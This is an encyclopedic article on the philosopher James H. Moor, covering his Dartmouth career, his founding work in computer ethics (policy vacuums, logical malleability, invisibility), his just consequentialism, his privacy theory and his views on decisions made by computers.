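# James H. Moor: Dartmouth philosopher of computing and a founder of computer ethics

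## Who was James Moor, and what was his career at Dartmouth?

James H. Moor (1942–2024) was an American philosopher who taught at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire from 1972 and helped found computer ethics as an academic field. He published on logic, the philosophy of mind, the philosophy of science and artificial intelligence, but most of his reputation comes from one article, "What Is Computer Ethics?", published in the journal *Metaphilosophy* in 1985. Herman Tavani (2025), in *James Moor’s Privacy Framework*, suggests that people today probably remember Moor best for his pioneering work on computer ethics, and regrets that his theory of privacy has not had the attention it deserves.

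Moor defined computer ethics as the study of the nature and social impact of computer technology, and the making and justifying of policies for its ethical use. Many of its questions are ordinary, and Moor and Endicott (1991) give several examples in *Computing and the Ring of Invisibility*, an article for Dartmouth's alumni magazine. Is it a prank or an invasion of privacy to get into another person's computer over a phone line and look through the files? Someone releases a virus into a network and calls it a test of the security system. Many people who would never steal from a store copy software without paying for it. Moor observed that people who would never open another person's filing cabinet will do much the same thing on a computer without noticing that it raises an ethical question.

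Moor's other main subject, the philosophy of computing, deals with what computers are and what they could do, including whether a machine can think or be conscious. Moor told Endicott that computers had succeeded at well-defined activities such as chess, and wondered about less well-defined ones, such as being a judge. He said his students often preferred a computer judge if they were innocent and a human judge if they were guilty.

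### From mathematics to Dartmouth

Moor earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the Ohio State University in 1965 and then a master's in philosophy from the University of Chicago. He taught for two years at Findlay College as a National Teaching Fellow before earning his PhD in the history and philosophy of science at Indiana University in 1972, according to Dartmouth's *Remembering James Moor, Trailblazing Scholar in the Philosophy of Computing*. Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science, supervised his thesis, "Computer Consciousness".

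As the thesis title suggests, Moor was interested in machines before he was interested in ethics. In a comment on *James Moor (1942-2024)* (2024), a death notice on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Vincent Müller says that Moor, like many in the field, started from logic and computation and added normative concerns later. Moor saw nothing odd in this route. His doctoral work asked what the human mind is like, which led easily to the question of what machines can do. In the 1991 article he pointed out that Pascal, who invented an adding machine, was a philosopher as well as a mathematician. He also contrasted Descartes, who argued that mere machines would never think, with Hobbes, who held that thinking was a kind of reckoning, and he treated Hobbes's view as the ancestor of the artificial intelligence of Moor's own day.

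Dartmouth hired Moor in 1972 as an assistant professor. He mainly taught Logic and Language, Philosophy of Mind, and Philosophy and Computers, and his classes often had more applicants than places. He became an associate professor in 1978 and a full professor in 1985, the year "What Is Computer Ethics?" was published. In 2009 the college appointed him Daniel P. Stone Professor in Intellectual and Moral Philosophy. He also chaired the philosophy department for many years, according to *Moor James*, from the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT), a scholarly society he once led. From 2010 he sat on a US National Academies committee, sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, that studied the ethical and social implications of fast-changing military technologies.

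Moor retired before his death, but Dartmouth does not give the year he left the Stone chair. It calls him professor emeritus, and John Kulvicki, a colleague in the department, says in the obituary that he has missed him since Moor's retirement. Accounts in which Moor holds the chair until his death are therefore wrong.

### A logic course without lectures

Moor changed how Dartmouth taught logic almost as soon as he arrived. In an introductory symbolic logic course, students learn to put arguments into formal notation and derive conclusions from premises line by line, using fixed rules. Moor taught this without lectures. Students read the textbook and did the exercises on their own, moving ahead at their own pace. On each class day they took a test in the morning and returned in the afternoon to go over their answers with Moor and a group of student tutors, whom he recruited from the top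 scorers of earlier terms.

Word of this reached John Kemeny, the mathematician who was then president of the college. He summoned Moor to ask whether a newcomer to the faculty had really done away with lectures. Moor brought final exams from before and after the change, on which the later students had scored higher. Dartmouth's account doesn't give the scores, and the later students may simply have been stronger. Dartmouth's logic courses have used the method ever since.

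Moor wrote *The Logic Book* with Merrie Bergmann and Jack Nelson. It came out in 1980 with original software and closely suited the Dartmouth logic course. It reached a fifth edition in 2009 and is still widely used. Timothy Rosenkoetter, who has long taught from it at Dartmouth, considers it a model for other teachers of how to make hard ideas clear, and ranks it among the most influential introductions to symbolic logic. His praise is that of a colleague in an obituary, but the book's many editions also suggest that it has been influential.

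Moor's software let students write proofs on a computer instead of on paper. One program let them manipulate Venn diagrams, in which overlapping circles represent classes of things. According to Moor and Endicott, students at Dartmouth and in other countries were using his programs by 1991, and a French translation of the Venn diagram program had just appeared. Moor regarded Dartmouth's advanced computer network as one of the college's distinguishing features and made a point of using it.

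Roberta Millstein, now a philosopher of science, took Moor's philosophy of science course as an undergraduate and, after graduating, wrote some of the code for his logic program in the 1980s. In a comment on the Daily Nous notice, she credits his classes, which were largely discussion, with turning her from computer programming to philosophy. When she came back to ask him for a graduate school reference, he noticed that Minnesota was missing from her list of universities and told her to apply there, and she was admitted.

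### The privacy warning

Moor said that his own work as a programmer also drew him to computer ethics, in *Making A Difference Award (2003)*, an interview for SIGCAS, the special interest group on computers and society of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). In the early 1970s Dartmouth had a single mainframe computer, which many people could use at once through time-sharing. While writing logic programs for students, Moor realised that he could observe and record what they were doing on the computer without their knowing it.

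Moor asked Dartmouth to require a privacy warning so that users would know when a program was saving information about their activities, and the college did. He described this as the beginning of "the first detailed code of computer ethics at Dartmouth".

The story comes from Moor's memory, in an interview some three decades or more after the event, and Dartmouth's obituary of him doesn't mention it. By the time of the interview, he had long since developed his theory of computer ethics, and the story is a clear example of what he called a policy vacuum, in which computers make a new action possible and people have no adequate rule on whether or how to do it. This is no reason to doubt that the college introduced a warning at his request, but it makes the interview better evidence of how Moor understood the origins of his interest than of Dartmouth's exact rules in the 1970s.

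Asked in the interview for the most pressing issues in the field, Moor named privacy and control. He worried that cloud computing would give users less say over their private information and give enormous power to the states and corporations that ran the cloud. He also admitted to having missed some things. When he started out, computers processed punch cards overnight, and it never occurred to him that one might someday fit inside a human body. Now he was telling his students that they were born human but would die cyborgs. He thought implants would make their lives longer and better, but he feared that hackers would attack the implants.

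### Honours

The interview accompanied Moor's first major award, the Making a Difference Award, which SIGCAS gave him in 2003. SIGCAS gives it to someone who is exemplary in promoting awareness of ethical and social issues in computing and of ethical professional practice. Qualifying work includes promoting privacy, security, trust and safety, and opening the computing professions to more people.

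In 2006, the American Philosophical Association gave Moor its Barwise Prize. The association set up the prize in 2002 and named it after the logician Jon Barwise. It recognizes "significant and sustained contributions to areas relevant to philosophy and computing". Logic List's *Luciano Floridi receives APA Barwise Prize in Philosophy and Computing* lists the earlier winners: Patrick Suppes of Stanford in 2002, Daniel Dennett of Tufts in 2003, Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia in 2004 and Hubert Dreyfus of Berkeley in 2005. David Chalmers won the year after Moor. Johnson was the only earlier winner who had made her name in computer ethics. Dennett and Chalmers are known as philosophers of mind, and Dreyfus as a critic of artificial intelligence.

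Eric Steinhart, whom Moor mentored for two decades after they met at Dartmouth in 1995, recalls in the comments on Daily Nous that Moor worked to get computing taken seriously when most philosophers were "extremely hostile to computers". Steinhart was a friend, and his description is sweeping. But the prize, an annual award from the profession's association, suggests that the hostility had eased a good deal by 2006.

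INSEIT gave Moor its Weizenbaum Award in 2017. The award is named after Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and later became a leading critic of artificial intelligence. According to INSEIT's *Weizenbaum Award*, the society gives it every two years to a member who has made significant contributions to information and computer ethics through research, service and vision, and presents it at its conference, Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry (CEPE). In 2017 CEPE met in Turin jointly with another conference, ETHICOMP. The programme of CEPE/ETHICOMP (2017) lists a plenary hour on June 8 for "Weizenbaum Award: James Moor". Horizon CDT's *ETHICOMP/CEPE 2017* (2017), an attendee's account, reports that he received the award and gave a keynote on the future of computer ethics and the challenges from AI.

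Moor received the Weizenbaum Award from INSEIT, a society he had led as president from 2004 to 2008, and the prize is only $500. The award is valuable because the judges worked in the field Moor had helped to start and were well placed to judge what he had added to it.

Moor also won fellowships and grants from the National Science Foundation, the National Endowment for the Humanities and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. Dartmouth gave him a senior faculty grant, an ethics research grant and grants for bringing mathematics into the curriculum.

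Moor died on September 11, 2024. That December the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, gave him its Future of Life Award posthumously. He shared it with Batya Friedman of the University of Washington, who founded value-sensitive design, an approach that considers human values while a technology is being designed, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who was early to raise the safety problems of AI systems. According to the institute's *Future of Life Award*, each winner receives $50,000, and the prize honours people who, without much recognition at the time, made the present much better than it might have been. The first two awards went to Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, Soviet officers whose decisions may have prevented nuclear war.

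Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2024* (2024), a press release of December 9, dates the ceremony to the previous day, at a private event in San Francisco; Dartmouth dates the award to the 9th. The institute cited "What Is Computer Ethics?" and two of its ideas, the policy vacuum and logical malleability, which is the capacity of a computer to be shaped to any activity that one can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and connecting logical operations. It also credited Moor with creating "the philosophical framework for understanding AI's ethical implications", which is generous, since the 1985 article concerns computers in general. Moor was also an unusual candidate for an award to unsung heroes, since he had prizes from SIGCAS, the American Philosophical Association and INSEIT, though the institute may have meant that he was little known to the wider public.

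Moor edited the journal *Minds and Machines* from 2001 to 2010, and in 2025 it published tribute papers to him. Researchr's page for the journal lists contributions by Charles Ess, John Weckert, Deborah Johnson, Herman Tavani, Richard Spinello, and Frances Grodzinsky with Keith Miller.

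## What did Moor contribute to the founding of computer ethics?

Moor was one of several founders of computer ethics, some of whom preceded him. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had helped develop electronic computers during the Second World War, raised many of the field's questions in *Cybernetics* (1948), *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) and a third book in the 1960s. He wrote about unemployment from automation, computer security, the responsibilities of computer professionals and the merging of human bodies with machines. Terrell Ward Bynum, a philosopher who collaborated with Moor, names Wiener as the founder of the field in *Computer and Information Ethics*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

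Bynum also grants that Wiener did not see himself as starting a new branch of ethics and never gave it a name. Wiener did not describe his method either, so Bynum reconstructs it from how Wiener handled particular problems, using Moor's terms from 1985. Bynum's encyclopedia entry may therefore make Wiener look more like a modern computer ethicist than his own writings would.

While teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia in 1976, Walter Maner noticed that computers often made ethical problems more complicated and seemed to create some entirely new ones. Unaware of Wiener's work on the subject, he named the field computer ethics and defined it as the study of ethical problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology". He taught one of the first university courses in it and in 1978 put together a "starter kit" for other teachers, which was published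 as a monograph in 1980. In *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, Maner (1996) recalls that at first he could hardly convince anyone that "computer ethics" was not an oxymoron.

Deborah Johnson, a colleague of Maner's at Old Dominion, published the first major textbook, *Computer Ethics*, in 1985, the same year as Moor's paper. It covered software ownership, privacy, professional responsibility and the distribution of power, and it set much of the field's agenda for more than a decade. Moor's contribution was to explain why computers in particular should raise so many ethical questions, while others named the field, taught its first course and wrote its textbook.

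### The argument of 1985

*What Is Computer Ethics?* (Moor, 1985) won an essay competition, and Bynum published it in a special issue of *Metaphilosophy*. Moor took the field to cover software and networks as well as hardware, and personal rules of conduct as well as public policy. He thought a typical problem starts with a policy vacuum, a new choice for which people have no adequate rule.

Moor thought that picking an ethical theory and applying it usually fails to fill the policy gap, because the people who need the policy are also in a conceptual muddle. They don't yet know what sort of thing they are making a policy about.

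Moor's example is the protection of computer programs. Calling this a matter of intellectual property leaves open whether a program is property at all, or is more like an idea or an algorithm, which nobody owns. If somebody does own it, it might be the expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally protects, or a process, which patents protect. It is also unclear whether the version that a machine reads is a copy of the version that a person reads. The answers affect which rules apply and settle some of the facts, such as when two programs count as the same program. Even once the concepts are clear, people have to work out what they value. If software is intellectual property, they still have to decide why the law should protect intellectual property.

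*Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer Ethics*, Moor's 1996 keynote address, published in 1998, describes how American law dealt with the muddle. Early in the twentieth century, an attempt to copyright piano rolls failed because people could not read them. In the 1960s, programmers began to submit printouts of their programs for copyright. People could read the printouts, but the programmers wanted to protect the version inside the machine. The law came to cover that version, and later programs on chips as well.

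Johnson (2001), in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, argues from the same case that there was no right answer for the lawyers to find. By deciding that copyright applied to software, and later that patents applied to some kinds of it, policy makers in a sense made software what it is. If she is right, clearing up a conceptual muddle is already part of the ethics, because people can make a moral choice without noticing it when they pick a concept. Moor had seen part of this when he wrote that the choice of concept affects the facts, but he treated conceptual analysis mainly as preparation for policy.

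For Moor, a basic problem in computer ethics is one in which computer technology is essential and people are unsure what to do, and even how to understand the situation. A burglar who steals office equipment, including computers, has done something wrong, but the theft is not a problem of this kind. The computers are incidental, and everyone knows what has happened and which rule applies.

Moor thought computers produce so many of these problems because of their logical malleability, which he considered their revolutionary feature. He did not think price, abundance or novelty explained the problems, since pencils are also cheap and plentiful, and computers are not new if one counts the abacus. Computers also keep getting smaller, faster and easier to use, which he thought helped them spread, but electric can openers have improved in the same ways.

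Moor held that computers are logically malleable in two ways. Syntactically, people can vary the number and kind of states a computer can be in, and the operations that take it from one state to the next. Semantically, they can let those states stand for anything, from sales on a stock market to the path of a spacecraft. The semantic side matters for policy because someone who thinks of a computer as a big calculator may conclude that scientific work should take precedence over word processing. Moor replied that the zeros and ones only label physical states and could just as well be called "yin" and "yang".

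Moor expected the computer revolution to go through the same two stages he saw in England's Industrial Revolution. In the introduction stage, people develop a technology, use it for existing jobs and ask how well it does them. This stage had taken about forty years for computers. In the permeation stage, which he thought computers were just entering, the technology becomes an integral part of institutions, and people start to ask what those institutions are for.

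Moor's example was the 1984 presidential election. Computers had counted votes for years, but television networks now also used them to project the result, and announced a winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. Besides asking how efficiently computers count votes in a fair election, people now had to ask what a fair election is and whether some voters should know the outcome before voting.

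On this basis, Moor argued that computer ethics has substantial practical importance. He reasoned that because computers are logically malleable, people will apply them on an enormous scale, transforming many activities and institutions. These changes will leave people without adequate policies or concepts for using computers, and such gaps characterize the basic problems of computer ethics.

Moor's first step, from malleability to transformation, is too strong. Malleability means that a computer could do many jobs, but people would not have given it those jobs if it had stayed huge and expensive, as Moor's own remarks on cheapness and size imply. The step from transformation to policy vacuum has better support, since both the software and election cases are examples of it.

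Maner agreed that policy vacuums were enough to justify a separate discipline, but he saw two difficulties. Vacuums are temporary, so the problems ethicists must address keep changing. Some disputes may also arise because policies clash, and writing more policy will not resolve those. Moor accepted that the work would never end, and in 1998 he treated this as part of what made the field special. Because computers are malleable, people will keep finding unpredictable uses for them, creating new vacuums as old ones are filled.

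### The invisibility factor

Moor knew that not everyone would share his forecast of a computer revolution, so he gave a second argument that did not depend on it. Most of the time, nobody can see what a computer is doing. People may know the inputs and outputs well but be only dimly aware of the processing in between. Moor thought this invisibility factor was already creating policy vacuums in 1985, and he distinguished three kinds of invisibility.

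Invisible abuse is the deliberate use of a computer's hidden operations to do wrong. When a bank calculates interest, rounding often leaves a fraction of a cent over. One programmer had a computer pay these fractions into his own account. Moor called this ordinary stealing, but he considered it a matter of computer ethics because the computer was essential to the theft and it was an open question what policy would best detect and prevent such thefts.

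Invisible programming values are harder to spot because no one has to intend harm. A programmer, like a builder, must make many decisions that the specifications leave open, and each one reflects a judgment about what matters that becomes part of the product. Moor's example was SABRE, an airline booking system that American Airlines promoted to others. It favored American's own flights and sometimes suggested one when a better flight was available. Braniff, a rival that had gone into bankruptcy for a time, sued American, claiming that the bias had contributed to its financial troubles.

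Moor added that a programmer trying to write a completely unbiased system would still have to choose whether to list airlines alphabetically, how many to show at once, and whether to include flights just before the time requested. Sometimes even the programmers are unaware of such values. A commission led by John Kemeny, Dartmouth's president, discovered that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had trained on a simulator that never presented several independent faults at once, which is what they faced in the 1979 accident.

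Invisible complex calculations are too large for people to check fully. In 1976 mathematicians at the University of Illinois proved the four-colour conjecture, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring areas match. They divided the problem into thousands of cases, which computers took more than a thousand hours to work through. Anyone can study the structure of the proof or check a particular part of the computer's work, but in practice no human could check all of it. The stakes were higher in another of Moor's examples, the military's use of computers in decisions about launching nuclear weapons. He pointed out that there might be no time to confirm a computer's assessment, and that deciding without computers might be even more dangerous.

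He regarded the invisibility factor as a dilemma. People do not want to inspect every transaction, and hidden operations save them immense effort, but those operations also expose them to abuse, bad values and error. Computers can help by searching for hidden information and displaying it, but someone has to know where they should search. This second argument is more modest than the first and in some ways stronger, because each of its cases had already happened.

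In the 1991 article for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, Moor and Endicott illustrated the same idea for general readers with a story from Plato's *Republic*. A shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. The character Glaucon tells the story to challenge Socrates to say why anyone should be moral if they can get away with injustice. Moor compared the shepherd to Stanley Mark Rifkin, a consultant who secretly used a bank's computer codes to send $10.2 million to a Swiss account and might never have been caught if he had not bragged. Moor thought computers made such conduct very tempting to some people, partly because the victim is so far away, but he did not blame computers for it.

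The article ends with a warning about computerized weapons. Moor asked whether people who can strike accurately from a great distance, without being detected or seeing their targets, would be more likely to turn to terrorism or war. He also feared that armed forces would be unable to resist handing more decisions to the weapons themselves, because computers react faster than people. Humans would nominally remain in charge, but an exchange of fire, perhaps started by accident, might accelerate beyond anyone's understanding or control, as computerized trading had done in the 1987 stock market crash. In 1985 Moor had left open how far to trust computers with nuclear decisions, but by 1991 he was more worried.

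### The uniqueness debate

Maner and Johnson began the uniqueness debate at Old Dominion in the 1970s, when Maner claimed that computers create wholly new ethical problems. Johnson disagreed. She holds that computers give old problems a new twist, and calls the results new species of traditional moral issues. Someone alone in a room can now press a few keys and launch a virus that disrupts thousands of lives. Nobody could do this before computers, but it is still a kind of harm, which is a familiar moral idea.

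Maner calls an issue unique if computers are essential to it, it exploits some special property of theirs, and it would not have arisen without them, at least in its present form. To test this, he looks for a comparable case with another kind of machine, from which people could carry over their moral intuitions. He applies the test to the theft of tiny sums from bank accounts. A programmer who takes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts makes $6,000 in a year, and no customer loses anything worth caring about. A heating-oil dealer who tried to keep back a cup from every delivery might need new meters accurate enough to do it, and would hardly profit. Maner concludes that computers have made possible a kind of stealing that takes nothing of significant value from anyone, whereas Moor called much the same scheme ordinary stealing.

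In the 1998 paper, Moor argued that computing technology is unique, chiefly because of its malleability. New ethical problems are not unique to computing, since medicine has them too. Doctors who can keep brain-dead patients going, for example, need a policy for such patients and an account of what counts as life. But Moor also held that no other technology has had, or will have, an impact of such scope, depth and novelty, which is why computing has its own field of ethics and toasters do not.

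He also thought Johnson's talk of species somewhat misleading, because a new species can change the genus. Americans once thought of privacy mainly as protection against government agents entering their homes. In the 1960s and 1970s the courts and the public extended the concept to personal decisions about contraception and abortion. As computer databases spread, the emphasis moved to personal information, so a new case classed under "privacy" falls into a category that computers have already changed. Moor called this change informational enrichment.

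Moor therefore largely agreed with Maner that the field deserves separate standing, and with Johnson that it doesn't need new moral foundations. Johnson accepts that new species of moral problem sometimes challenge the old categories, and denies only that they require new ethical theories. Moor didn't call for new theories either, and he thought general ethics was essential to the field. He also thought basic human values were stable enough for people in different cultures to reason together about computing.

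Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, trace the debate to two readings of Moor's policy vacuum, a radical one that leads to Maner's position and a conservative one that leads to Johnson's. They reject both positions. They argue that none of Maner's cases is indisputably unique, and that a unique topic would not by itself make a unique discipline. They also argue that Johnson gives no way to choose among the standard ethical theories. They propose their own theory, Information Ethics, which gives some moral standing to everything that exists, considered as information.

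Their objection to Maner does little to weaken Moor's argument, which did not depend on any single unprecedented problem. Moor's comparison between computing and every other technology, past and future, is easier to challenge, because it is a matter of degree and he asserted it without a way to measure it.

### Values that nobody disputes yet

In *Method in Computer Ethics* (2000), the philosopher of technology Philip Brey accepts Moor's view that the field should produce policies, but thinks Moor starts too late. According to Brey, Moor mostly has in mind problems that people have already recognised. Many computer systems look morally neutral but are not, and their effects go unnoticed because the systems are too complex or too little known. Brey wants ethicists to examine these systems before controversy arises, and calls this disclosive computer ethics.

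Brey suggests starting with a value that most of society shares, such as privacy or justice, understood in a loose, everyday sense. The researcher then looks at how features of the system support or undermine it. A search engine, for example, may reduce people's control over information about themselves. After this analysis, the researcher brings in a detailed theory of privacy and works towards a policy. He prefers this order because a reader who rejects the theory can still accept the finding. The work needs computer scientists and social scientists as well as philosophers, because it requires understanding how the system works and how people use it.

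Brey discusses Moor's policy vacuum but not his invisibility factor. Under that heading, Moor had already described values in a program that go unnoticed, sometimes even by the programmer. His questions about how to list flights amount to a small disclosive study of the kind Brey recommends. Brey is unfair if he means that Moor overlooked hidden values.

Brey has a better case on method. American Airlines' rivals were already in court over SABRE, and only a nuclear accident exposed the gap in the Three Mile Island simulator. Moor gave no procedure for finding such problems earlier, and admitted that we do not always know where to look. His criterion for a basic problem also requires that people be uncertain what to do, and nobody is uncertain about a system that seems to be working well. Brey's proposal fills a gap in Moor's account, though Moor had come close to identifying it himself.

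### Beyond computers

Moor made a similar argument about new technologies in general in *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, published in 2005 and reprinted in a later collection. The paper covers genetic technology, neurotechnology and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at a minute scale). Moor denied that the outcome of technological development is inevitable. He argued that people can choose, at least collectively, which technologies to have and how to use them, and that the question is how well they will choose.

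Moor proposed that ethicists should assess a technology before, during and after its development, work closely with the scientists and engineers building it, and offer more practical guidance than they can get by applying abstract theories. In 1998, he had said of computing that people must keep revisiting their concepts and policies as new uses and consequences appear. The first proposal extends that view to other technologies. Because ethicists would keep revising their assessments, they would not need an accurate forecast at the start.

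The wider argument makes computing look less exceptional than it did in 1998. If genetics and nanotechnology need the same treatment, then powerful new technologies in general create policy vacuums, as Johnson had suggested with her examples of cloning and the atom bomb. Moor could still reply that computing creates more policy vacuums than other technologies do.

John Weckert, who had written with Moor on nanotechnology, took up the 2005 argument in a tribute paper that researchr lists under *Minds and Machines* for 2025. He accepts the three proposals and wants ethicists to consider the natural environment as well. For example, farmers can save herbicide by using AI to spray individual weeds instead of whole fields. But this also helps to sustain large-scale monoculture, and the equipment takes energy and mined metals to make and ends up as electronic waste. Weckert would involve environmental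 scientists from the beginning, and would use the early stages of a technology to question even values that Moor took as basic, such as autonomy. This extension of Moor's programme makes the ethicist's work harder, since it involves judging a whole system of farming as well as a sprayer.

In another of the tributes, Charles Ess, a scholar of digital media ethics, calls the 1985 paper a foundational turning point and says that the great majority of his colleagues in computer ethics agree. He values it because it requires ethicists to work through the conceptual questions before applying a utilitarian or other ready-made answer, and to learn how the technology works. Ess was honouring a friend, and he acknowledges that documenting the paper's full influence would be a research project of its own. The work of Moor's critics may be better evidence of that influence. Maner, Johnson, Brey, and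 Floridi and Sanders disagreed about what computer ethics should be, but each found it necessary to start from Moor's paper or argue with it.

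## How did Moor think we should judge computing policies and decisions made by computers?

In two papers of the late 1990s, Moor wrote about how people who face a policy vacuum should choose a rule to fill it. In 1979, before he wrote about policy vacuums, he had asked the related question of when people should let a computer decide for them.

### Core values

In his 1998 paper, Moor argued against cultural relativism, the view that local customs and laws settle what is right. He thought it especially unhelpful for computing. A web page may originate in one country, pass through several others and appear on a screen in yet another, and a relativist has no good reason to prefer the customs of any one of them. If a use of computers is new, there may be no custom anywhere to consult.

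Moor started from goods that he thought nearly everyone values: life, happiness, ability, freedom, knowledge, resources and security. Cultures express these core values in very different ways and often distribute the goods unequally, but he argued that no culture could survive if it disregarded them entirely. Its members must find food and raise their young, which takes at least some ability, knowledge, freedom, resources and security.

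He also accused relativists of what he called the Many/Any Fallacy, which is to conclude that any option is acceptable because many are. For example, a travel agent can send someone from Boston to Madrid by many routes, but not through the centre of the Earth.

The argument from survival proves less than Moor needed. It shows at most that a community must secure these goods for enough of its members to survive, and a slave society can do that. Moor recognized this problem. He wrote that even the most evil villain holds core values on his own behalf, and that to be ethical a person must also respect the core values of others. He didn't derive this further requirement from survival.

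People who do take the step can argue from the same list of benefits and harms, whatever their culture, and Moor thought many of their disputes would then turn out to be about facts. For example, some people wanted to limit free speech on the internet because they expected unrestricted speech to destabilize society or cause severe psychological damage, and researchers can look for evidence of both effects.

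### Justice first, then consequences

Respecting other people's core values can't mean never harming anyone, since punishment and self-defence both do harm. In *Just consequentialism and computing*, Moor (1999) proposed a way to decide which harms a policy may cause. He wanted to combine consequentialism, which judges policies by their results, with theories that emphasize rights and duties. Philosophers often presented the two as incompatible, and he complained that this left applied ethicists choosing solutions from a set of inconsistent principles.

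Moor's procedure begins with a test of justice adapted from his Dartmouth colleague Bernard Gert. To test a policy, someone describes it using only the features that matter morally, then asks what would happen if everyone knew about it and could follow it. Gert called this point of view the blindfold of justice because the person judging does not know who will gain or lose.

A company that secretly puts defective chips in its products fails the test because its managers would have to allow other manufacturers to endanger them in the same way. A person whose electronic home system reports intruders to the police passes because others who follow the same policy will harm only those who unjustly harm them first.

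After discarding the unjust policies, people compare the remaining ones by their consequences. Moor required them only to choose a very good policy, not necessarily the best one.

Moor's 1998 paper contains a case that shows how the two steps fit together, although he had not yet published the theory. It concerns cookies, pieces of information about a user's preferences that a website leaves on the user's computer. He listed six policies that a site might follow:

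- destroy information on the user's hard disk;
- take information from the disk without the user's knowledge;
- leave a cookie without telling the user;
- leave a cookie and tell the user;
- leave and take nothing permanent;
- explain cookies and let the user accept or refuse them.

Destroying or secretly taking information fails the test of justice, because nobody could accept everyone being allowed to do this to other people's records. Consequences help to rank the remaining policies. A cookie lets the site serve the user better next time. Telling the user about it is better than hiding it, and offering a choice is better still, because the user gains control as well as knowledge. Moor ranked offering a choice highest, but he thought a site that left nothing on the disk would also have a just and good policy.

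The secret cookie is harder to judge. The user may benefit, but the policy may involve some deception, and impartial people could disagree about whether that makes it unjust. Gert allows for such disagreement, because people wearing his blindfold may give different weights to the same benefits and harms. The philosopher John Rawls had proposed a similar test, the veil of ignorance, but Moor thought it left no room for disagreement.

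Moor was not entirely clear about what to do with policies whose justice is disputed. He ruled out only those that every rational, impartial person would call unjust, which leaves the disputed ones as options, but he then wrote of choosing among just policies. He did not expect to remove all disagreement. He compared making policy to sailing, where everyone avoids the reef, but reasonable sailors may prefer different courses and all have to make corrections along the way.

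A more serious difficulty is how broadly to describe a policy before testing it. In another of Moor's examples, a woman illegally copies her word processing software for a poor graduate student who could never have bought it. Moor rejected this because other people could then break copyright law, and other laws too, whenever they thought it would help someone. But her act also fits a much narrower policy of copying software only for people who cannot afford it, which impartial people might well accept. Moor granted that a better law might permit more copying. He relied on Gert's idea of morally relevant features to decide how a policy should be described, but he didn't explain why the broad description was right in this case.

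Richard Spinello made the theory the subject of his 2025 tribute to Moor, which researchr lists under the title *Moor's theory of just consequentialism*.

### Privacy

Moor also used the theory to explain what is wrong with some invasions of privacy. In 1990 the software company Lotus planned to sell a database with the names, addresses, incomes and buying habits of 120 million Americans, but dropped the plan after a public outcry. Marketers would have gained a great deal, but an ordinary consequentialist could object that some of the people listed might lose jobs or insurance as a result.

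Moor thought the plan would be unjust even if nobody suffered in this way. If Lotus is allowed to release such information because the benefits seem large, then anyone else is allowed to put people at similar risk for the same reason. People often misjudge benefits and risks, so no impartial person would agree to a rule that allows this.

In a 1997 paper on privacy, Moor described computerized information as "greased" because it slides easily from one place to another. Details that someone gives to a bank can soon reach people who want them for different purposes. Moor therefore defined privacy by who may have access to information in which situation. A patient's medical record, for example, is open to the doctor who treats the patient but closed to the patient's employer.

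In *James Moor's Privacy Framework*, Tavani traces how Moor's early privacy papers grew into a systematic theory, and argues that researchers in the ethics of technology, especially AI, would benefit from exploring it further. Tavani wrote about privacy with Moor in 2001, so he is not a neutral judge of whether the theory has been neglected.

In his tribute, Charles Ess credits Moor with contributing early to the idea that privacy depends on relationships and settings. Helen Nissenbaum later developed this idea as "contextual integrity", which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it comes from. If Ess is right, Moor's approach may be more widely used than Tavani's complaint suggests, though mostly under Nissenbaum's name.

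### Evidence of competence

Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, first argued that computers do make decisions, in the full sense of examining the options, weighing them and selecting one. His example was a checkers program by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel, which looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula. The program adjusted the weights in the formula as it played more games, often against itself, and eventually beat a champion.

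Moor argued that making a decision doesn't require consciousness, because drivers make complex decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. He also thought it was risky to say that only the people using a computer make decisions. People who delegate decisions to a computer also give it control, and anyone who overlooks this will underestimate what computers could do to society.

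Moor thought we need evidence to judge whether a computer can decide well, and that the right kind of evidence depends on how clear the standards are. A bet on a horse either wins or loses, so a long record of winning bets is enough to show that the bettor decides well, even if the bettor can't explain them. Nobody can count a professor's correct and incorrect essay grades in this way, so we have to look at the reasons the professor gives.

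Moor thought people could assess a computer's reasons too. MYCIN, a medical program, recommended drugs for bacterial infections using more than 200 rules, and it could show a physician how it had reached a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

Moor held that people can establish a computer's competence without examining its internal workings, although he thought examining them often helps. We judge other people's competence without looking inside their heads. But MYCIN's explanations were good evidence partly because they came from the same rules as its recommendations. If a machine gave persuasive reasons that had little to do with how it reached its decisions, those reasons would be much weaker evidence of its competence, and someone would have to examine its internal workings.

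Moor's approach set him against two well-known critics of artificial intelligence. One was Hubert Dreyfus, who concluded in 1972 that further significant progress was extremely unlikely. Dreyfus cited the field's early failures and argued that intelligent behaviour depends on human capacities that nobody can program, such as grasping a whole situation at once. Moor replied that early failures could be held against any young science. He agreed that people grasp situations as a whole and that computers were very poor at this, especially with ambiguous language such as puns. But he argued that an ability that seems to follow no rules may still depend on processes that we are unaware of and that a computer could carry out. Computers have since become fluent in ambiguous language, which counts against Dreyfus's prediction and supports Moor's decision to leave the question open.

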